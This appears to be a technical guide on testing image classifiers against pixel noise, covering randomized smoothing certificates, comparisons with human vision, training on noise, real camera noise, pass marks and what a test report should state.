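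A partly random change can cause an error at a smaller size than fully random noise. If an attacker can use only m of the n directions, chosen at random, but can pick the worst change within them, the smallest change that causes an error is about √(n/m) times the unrestricted minimum. With 1% of the directions, the change must be about ten times as long as that minimum. In one demonstration, adding a combination of words too faint to see, such as "NIPS" and "SPAIN", made a network label a photograph "pineapple".

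Across four networks, each tested on 1,000 pictures, the average measured distance was within 10% of this prediction. The measurements stopped at m = n/100, so they support the √n ratio for fully random noise only by extrapolation.

Franceschi tested fully random noise under the weaker condition that the boundary near the picture fits between two parallel flat surfaces. The predictions were accurate for the network VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet pictures with several kinds of uniform noise. A second test added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels in 30,000 pictures. The ratio was mostly between half and twice √n, but it was higher for some pictures with large white areas, possibly because those areas are often background.

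The √n ratio also depends on the classifier using many intensities. If a classifier uses only one, and we measure a change by its largest effect on any intensity, random and worst-case changes need to be about equally large to alter the predicted class.

A model can also perform well under random changes while losing very little ordinary accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The accuracy lost by resisting nearly all random changes vanishes as the number of inputs grows, but the accuracy lost by resisting the worst change does not. The setting is simple, but the result suggests that noise curves could keep improving without similar progress against attacks.

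### Turning noisy votes into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing obtains a guarantee from noise by building a new classifier. It makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs the original network on each, and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class wins a share p of all possible votes, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

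$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority. With two classes, the proof has three steps:

1. An attacker moves the picture by a distance d, which moves the centre of the noise by the same amount.
2. Among all networks that give the top class a share p before the move, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. This follows from a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma.
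3. For that network, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away before the move and σΦ⁻¹(p) − d afterwards. The top class keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the votes, which is above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

If the top class gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. This is the same formula that estimates the distance to the original network's nearest error when the boundary is flat. Here, R is a distance within which the voting classifier's answer cannot change, whatever the shape of the original network's boundary.

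The tester can only estimate the share p from a sample, so the calculation uses a lower confidence limit for p. With a 0.1% risk of overstating the radius, 99 votes out of 100 guarantee a radius of about 0.34, 990 out of 1,000 guarantee 0.49, and 99,000 out of 100,000 guarantee 0.57. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can guarantee, if they all agree, is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 here. The tester should first pick the winning class from a separate small set of draws, because choosing it from the same votes would bias the result. The guarantee still holds with clipping, because clipping can be treated as the first step of the original network.

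The guarantee covers only the voting classifier. Most systems run the original network once on each picture, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and a change much smaller than R may make the network wrong. The network may even misclassify the clean picture while classifying most of the noisy copies correctly.

Like agreement with the clean prediction, the guarantee concerns stability, not correctness. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certified at every radius. Certified accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size, should therefore appear beside ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported both for ImageNet, using 500 test pictures.

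| Guaranteed radius | Ordinary accuracy of the voting classifier | Certified accuracy | Share of right answers with the guarantee | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 73% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 65% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 27% | 1.00 |

These radii are small compared with the noise. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy is at a distance of 97 from the picture, but the guarantee covers changes of only up to 0.5. A change of 0.5 could shift one intensity by about half its range, or every intensity by a third of a step.

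The original network must also classify noisy pictures well, which usually means training on them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for three earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 10% to 13% after ordinary training, which is close to guessing among ten classes, and 56% to 70% after training with noise.

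### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Computing time is still the main obstacle. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 noise draws each takes over 1,500 hours on a GPU. It trains a second network to predict the vote shares instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports nearly ten times faster certification.

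Other researchers have tried to get larger radii. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses tighter confidence limits, which give a larger radius from the same votes. Another approach uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise before the network classifies each copy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that certified accuracy falls much more slowly with radius when a denoiser is used. But Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that one such method needed 52 minutes for a single ImageNet picture with 10,000 noisy copies. They trained one network to both remove the noise and classify the picture, and report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than an earlier diffusion method, with about 1/85 of the computation.

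*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a test that needs fewer network runs but gives a weaker guarantee. On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of pictures using 2,000 runs each. The new test certified 56% using 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. Over many future pictures, at most 5% should receive approval on average after an attacker has changed their label, but this guarantee doesn't apply to any particular picture.

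*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing method that needs no sampling, objects that smoothing can certify a picture wrongly. It calls even a 0.1% risk unacceptable where security is critical, and argues that lowering the risk takes many more draws. The argument about draws is weak for typical pictures. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, reducing the risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.572 to 0.568. The objection does hold for anyone who needs a guarantee with no risk.

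### What a tester can conclude about attacks

A failure rate clearly above zero is good evidence of nearby errors. If an ordinary network fails on 1% of draws at σ = 0.1, there is probably an error a few tenths away from the clean picture. The isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are that close to an error.

Observing no failures is much weaker evidence of safety. If none of 1,000 draws fails at σ = 0.1, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and even a flat boundary could be just 0.27 from the clean picture. A million draws without a failure would raise that distance only to 0.45.

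If the boundary is curved, an error could be even closer. Every draw on a CIFAR-10 picture lands about 5.5 away from the clean picture, so none falls in the small region around it where an attacker would search. An error region there can be too narrow for any draw to land in it.

A tester worried about deliberate changes should therefore also run a gradient search on the clean pictures. If the search finds an error, that picture is unsafe at that distance. If it finds none, a better search might still find one, and ruling that out requires a certificate. A smoothing certificate applies only if the system in use also classifies each picture by a vote over noisy copies.

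## What a pass or a failure says about use outside the test

Failing a noise test doesn't count against a model's fitness for its job if the noisy images no longer show enough to recognise. A pass counts in the model's favour only if it would also cope with noise it did not train on.

### Whether people can still recognise the pictures

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three ImageNet networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on twelve kinds of image degradation. Most experiments had five or six participants, and the experiments together produced 82,880 answers. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask that limited further processing in the brain. They then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would score 6.25%.

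For the noise experiment, the researchers turned the photographs grey, cut their contrast to 30% and added a random amount between −w and w to each pixel, at eight values of w. People were clearly more accurate than all three networks. As the noise grew, people kept spreading their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while ResNet-152 eventually labelled almost every picture "bottle". At w = 0.35, people were right about 46% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary colour pictures was right about 6% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

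Those failures count because people could still recognise many of the pictures. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.35/√3, or about 0.20, which is close to severity 3 of ImageNet-C. But it was effectively stronger than that, because the picture underneath had only 30% of its contrast. The equivalent noise on a full-contrast photograph would have a standard deviation of about 0.67.

Human accuracy sets only a lower limit on what is recognisable. The participants had one brief look, and even on undistorted colour pictures they scored 88.5%. A network trained on the uniform noise scored about 80% at w = 0.35, so the pictures contained much more usable information than people extracted. If people fail too, a tester can train a network on exactly that noise to check whether the task is still possible.

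Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, ran this check on a benchmark of six artificial distortions. On pictures covered with irrelevant stickers, further training on the distortions raised a large transformer's accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4%. Some of its failures before that training were therefore not due to information missing from the pictures.

Comparing a model with people also requires a short list of categories, since nobody can pick from 1,000 classes in two seconds. How the tester groups the classes can change the result. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities within each category. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so a network that gives every class 0.001 would answer "dog". Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, which removes the advantage of categories with more classes.

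### Newer comparisons with people

The 2018 result no longer holds for the best models. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including some with uniform noise. The best models were more accurate than people on most sets. More training data had the largest effect. A vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures beat the human average over all 17 sets.

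People and models still made their errors on different pictures. The researchers measured this with error consistency, where o is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong and e is the share expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 95% of the pictures. If their errors are independent, they are expected to be both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the pictures, and agreement at that level gives κ = 0. If they are wrong on exactly the same pictures, κ is 1.

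In 2025, Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and models. They showed the six distortions to 19 people for 2.5 seconds per picture, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. None of the six is pixel noise, so this is indirect evidence about a noise sweep. It suggests that human accuracy is now a modest standard for current models, and that a model well below it has a real weakness.

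When error consistency is low, a person and a model tend to fail on different pictures, so a person who reviews the model's answers will catch many of its errors. But the model can also fail on pictures that any person would find easy, even if its accuracy matches a human's.

### How training on noise can teach the test

Developers often add noise to some of the training pictures. The network then adjusts its weights θ to minimise its average loss over noisy copies:

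$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[-\ln p_y\big(\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon)\big)\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is the cross-entropy loss, which a tester can also report in a noise sweep. If the test uses the same noise, the developer has already optimised the network for it.

A network can learn to classify noisy pictures accurately when only a small share of its training pictures are noisy. In January 2026, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* reported on ResNet-18 networks trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with ten training runs at each setting. Networks trained only on clean pictures scored about 25% on test pictures with 20% salt-and-pepper noise. When 10 to 20% of the training pictures were noisy, that accuracy rose to about 91%, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 91% to 92%.

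In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* (2024), Chuah, Yan and colleagues found a similar benefit for chest X-rays with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08. Training on partly noisy pictures improved results on noisy X-rays without a significant loss on clean ones.

Both results are useful to someone who knows what noise the system's images will contain. But both tests of pixel noise used the same kind and strength of noise in training and testing, so the scores show little about any other noise.

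The benefit of training on noise can be extremely narrow. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on uniform noise and tested it on salt-and-pepper noise, which people see as similar, and it scored at chance. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did almost as badly on uniform noise. They trained two more networks, each on every distortion except one of these two noises, and these scored only 11% and 14% on the noise left out. The network trained on uniform noise alone scored about 8% on ordinary colour photographs.

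Rusak, Schott and colleagues got much better transfer in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on half clean and half noisy pictures. The table shows their results on ImageNet-C, where three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise. The paper gives averages over all 15 corruptions and over the 12 that are not noise, and the noise column is calculated from those two averages.

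| Training | Clean pictures | Three kinds of noise | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 59% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 65% | 45.2% |
| Speckle noise | 75.8% | 54% | 44.5% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 65% | 47.7% |
| AugMix (varied image edits, no added noise) | 77.5% | 40% | 50.4% |

Training on noise helped by 27 to 38 points on noise, but by only 2 to 5 points on blur, weather effects and other corruptions. The AugMix network would rank below every noise-trained network in the table on a noise test, although it did best on the other twelve corruptions.

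Rusak and colleagues think the 2018 networks failed to transfer because their training noise was far too strong, which made the networks fit that one noise distribution. This is plausible, since the choice of σ mattered a great deal in Rusak and colleagues' own experiments. But the 2018 networks were also trained from scratch, with noise only on low-contrast grey pictures, so noise strength may not fully explain the failure.

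The learned noise in the table comes from a small second network that turns normally distributed random numbers into noise, independently at each pixel. This network is trained to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier is trained to lower it. The median length of noise needed to cause an error in the ordinary ResNet-50 was 15.7 for learned noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, these are RMS changes of about 0.04 and 0.10. The shape of the noise distribution can therefore matter a lot, even at the same RMS change.

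Many current models were probably trained on noisy pictures even if nobody deliberately added the noise. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of pictures from the web, and easily found examples that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They argue that a good score on ImageNet-C may only reflect training on such pictures. Their evidence doesn't show how many noisy pictures were in a model's training data or how much each one helped. The source of a model's ability to handle noise matters if a buyer treats the noise test as a stand-in for unforeseen changes, but not if the buyer cares only about noise.

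### Retesting a model that trained on noise

A retest can show whether a pass reflects one familiar kind of noise or something broader:

1. Ask which kinds and strengths of noise the developer used in training, and on what share of the pictures. If nobody knows, assume that the model has met Gaussian noise.
2. Measure accuracy on clean pictures, if possible beside a version of the same model that trained without noise.
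3. Test the training noise at levels between and beyond those used in training.
4. Test at least two kinds of noise that the developer did not use, with RMS changes matched to the training noise.
5. Test one change that is not noise, such as blur.
6. At every level, record accuracy, true-class probability and top-class confidence.
7. Keep the choice of noise from the developer until the model is final.

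A network trained on heavy noise can still fail at moderate noise. Rusak and colleagues measured how much Gaussian noise it took to cause the first error as the noise grew. A network trained on clean pictures and pictures with noise at σ = 0.5 failed at a median RMS change of about 0.19, well below the noise it had trained on. A network trained on five noise levels from σ = 0.08 to 0.38 failed at about 0.34. The first network probably failed earlier because it wasn't trained on moderate noise.

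The new noise must also differ enough from the training noise. For both of those networks, the median changes needed with Gaussian and uniform noise were almost identical, so testing a Gaussian-trained network on uniform noise reveals little about how it handles unfamiliar noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, exchanged pixels and noise smoothed over neighbouring pixels are better choices.

The retest should also measure confidence, because training on noisy pictures can change it separately from accuracy. In the January 2026 study, the loss on clean pictures rose as more of the training set contained salt-and-pepper noise, but accuracy on clean pictures fell by only about a percentage point. If that loss was the usual cross-entropy, the networks were assigning less probability to the true class, making more confident errors, or both.

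If a model passes on the kind of noise it was trained on but fails on kinds it wasn't trained on, the pass is still valid for a system that will encounter only the training noise. However, a specification shouldn't describe the model as "robust to noise".

### How camera noise differs

The sweeps described so far use generated noise, usually independent at every pixel. Real camera noise depends on brightness, and the camera changes it when processing the image, before saving the file.

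A sensor has shot noise, whose variance grows with brightness, and read noise, which comes from the electronics and stays roughly constant. Take an invented sensor in dim light that collects 625 electrons at a white pixel and adds read noise with a standard deviation of 5 electrons. On a scale where white is 1, the noise in the raw signal is

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{\sqrt{625x + 25}}{625}$$

This gives noise of 0.041 at white and 0.012 at 5% of that brightness. The camera then applies a tone curve that lightens the shadows. A typical curve, x^(1/2.2), has a slope of 0.45 at white and about 2.3 at 5% brightness. Multiplying the noise by these slopes gives stored noise of about 0.019 in the white area and 0.028 in the dark one, so the dark area is now the noisier of the two. A Gaussian test with one σ for the whole picture doesn't match the noise before or after the tone curve.

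Both stored values are also well below 0.08, the mildest Gaussian noise level in ImageNet-C. A cheaper sensor or a darker scene could produce much more noise, but if a model fails only at σ = 0.38, images taken in a well-lit factory may never be noisy enough to make it fail.

Processing also correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. Most sensors record one colour per pixel, so the camera estimates the other two from the neighbours, and many cameras then smooth the result. Shrinking the picture removes less of this correlated noise. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the σ of independent noise to a quarter of its original value, but if the camera has already averaged the noise over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, about 58% remains. A test with independent noise of the same σ would therefore be too easy for a system that shrinks such pictures.

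A tester can imitate noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels by smoothing the generated noise and then scaling it back up to the intended σ. When Rusak and colleagues allowed their learned training noise to be correlated within 3 × 3 areas, the network did better on simulated snow, but its average over the other corruptions was slightly lower.

Real pictures also combine noise with blur and compression. In dim light a camera uses a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, and JPEG compression changes the noise. A test of noise alone can therefore be badly misleading, as it was for the noise-trained network in the previous section that failed on JPEG files.

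It is often practical to test the camera directly:

1. Fix the camera in front of a still scene that contains labelled objects.
2. Take about 50 photographs at each light level and sensitivity setting, using the same file format as the working system.
3. Average the 50 photographs. If the noise is independent from one photograph to the next, the average has about 14% of the noise of a single one.
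4. Run the classifier on the single photographs and on the average, and compare the accuracies.
5. Repeat with as many scenes as possible, and treat each scene as one item when calculating the standard error.

The difference between one photograph of a scene and the average of many is a sample of the real noise, which can be used to choose σ and the smoothing for a larger synthetic test. The comparison misses faults that are the same in every photograph, such as stuck pixels and steady blur. Testing those requires a reference from a better camera.

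### Whether robustness to noise extends to other changes

Passing a noise test is weak evidence that a classifier will handle the new backgrounds, viewpoints, lighting and types of object found in use. In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between collections of photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, though it didn't close the gap in accuracy between collections.

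A small experiment from June 2026 shows the same limit even among artificial changes. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* fitted noise inside a network to the effects of one kind of image change, then tested the network on other kinds. Noise fitted to Gaussian noise also protected well against impulse noise, and vice versa. Noise fitted to motion blur, rotation or a black square over part of the picture gave little protection against the other changes. The main network was small and classified pictures of clothing, so the exact pattern may not hold for large models.

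The ImageNet-C results in the table above are more favourable, since noise training improved accuracy on other corruptions. The improvement was a few points, though, and the test images were all ImageNet photographs altered by a program, so they contained no new kinds of scene.

The noise test is more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability. It needs no new pictures or labels, and it changes one thing at a time. Before anyone pays for a field trial, a short run can show that a model labels everything as one class or that its confidence stays high as its accuracy collapses. Rerunning the test after each update will show whether something has broken.

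Failure at a noise level that the camera will produce is reason enough not to deploy a model. A model that passes may still fail for reasons other than pixel noise. For example, a model for hospital scans needs to be tested on scans from any new hospital where it will be used, because differences in equipment, staff and patients affect far more than pixel noise.

### Setting a pass mark

Chuah and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no widespread guidelines for evaluating a model's robustness. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 sorts methods for assessing neural networks into statistical, formal and empirical ones. It describes how to plan an assessment but doesn't set a required accuracy, so testers have to base the pass mark on what the classifier will be used for.

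The pass mark should set a minimum accuracy, not only a limit on how far accuracy may fall. A classifier that always gives the same answer would meet that limit, because noise never changes its answer. It would also be perfectly robust by the definition of Chuah and colleagues, who call a classifier robust if it performs about equally well with and without an added change.

A working system meets a mixture of noise levels. If a share w_j of its pictures has noise of level σ_j, its expected accuracy is

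$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_j w_j\,A(\sigma_j)$$

Chuah and colleagues studied mixtures by adding noise to a random 20%, 40% or more of the test pictures and averaging over 200 selections. With enough selections, the average approaches the value from this formula, so a tester who has run a noise sweep can calculate that value without running the model again.

Suppose a camera sorts fruit, and the operator can accept three errors in 100. The required accuracy is then 97%. Measurements from the camera and the noise sweep give these invented figures:

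| Conditions | Share of pictures | σ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 0.02 | 99% |
| Artificial light | 25% | 0.05 | 97% |
| Night | 5% | 0.10 | 85% |

The expected accuracy is 0.7 × 99 + 0.25 × 97 + 0.05 × 85, or 97.8%, so the model seems to pass, but it misclassifies 15 of every 100 pictures taken at night. If all the night pictures come from one shift, the machine is unusable on that shift. The operator should set a minimum accuracy for each condition as well as for the average, and could either add lighting at night or have people do that shift's work.

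The result must also exceed the 97% pass mark by more than the sampling error. With 2,000 test images, the 95% interval around 97.8% is at most about ±0.6 points, so all of it lies above 97%. With 200 images, it is about ±1.2 points or more, and the true figure could easily be below 97%. A tester can calculate the exact interval by giving each image one score, a weighted average over the noise levels, and applying the general standard error formula to those scores.

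Missing a tumour is usually worse than sending a healthy patient for a second scan, so a medical system needs a separate pass mark for each kind of error. If the system refers low-confidence images to a person, the pass marks should apply to the answers it accepts, and there should be a limit on how many images it may refer.

The operator should set all these marks before seeing the results. Otherwise they could easily choose the noise level at which a favoured model happens to pass.

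### What a test report should state

Another tester should be able to repeat the test and judge whether it fits a different use. That requires the following details:

- The exact version of the model, and any noise used in its training.
- The source, number and class balance of the images, and whether the tester chose them by how some model had classified them.
- The kind of noise, its formula, and every level as σ on the 0 to 1 scale or as a fraction of pixels.
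- The order of resizing, adding noise, clipping, compression and normalisation, and the RMS change measured on the finished images.
- The number of draws per image, the random seeds and the code.
- Clean accuracy, then accuracy, mean true-class probability and mean top-class confidence at every level, each with its interval.
- The accuracy for each class, and how often the model chose each class at the strongest level.
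- The results on noise that the developer did not use in training.
- How well people recognised a sample of the same noisy pictures, with their viewing time.
- The noise measured in the camera that the system will use, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it.
- The pass marks, the reasons for them and the date on which the operator set them.
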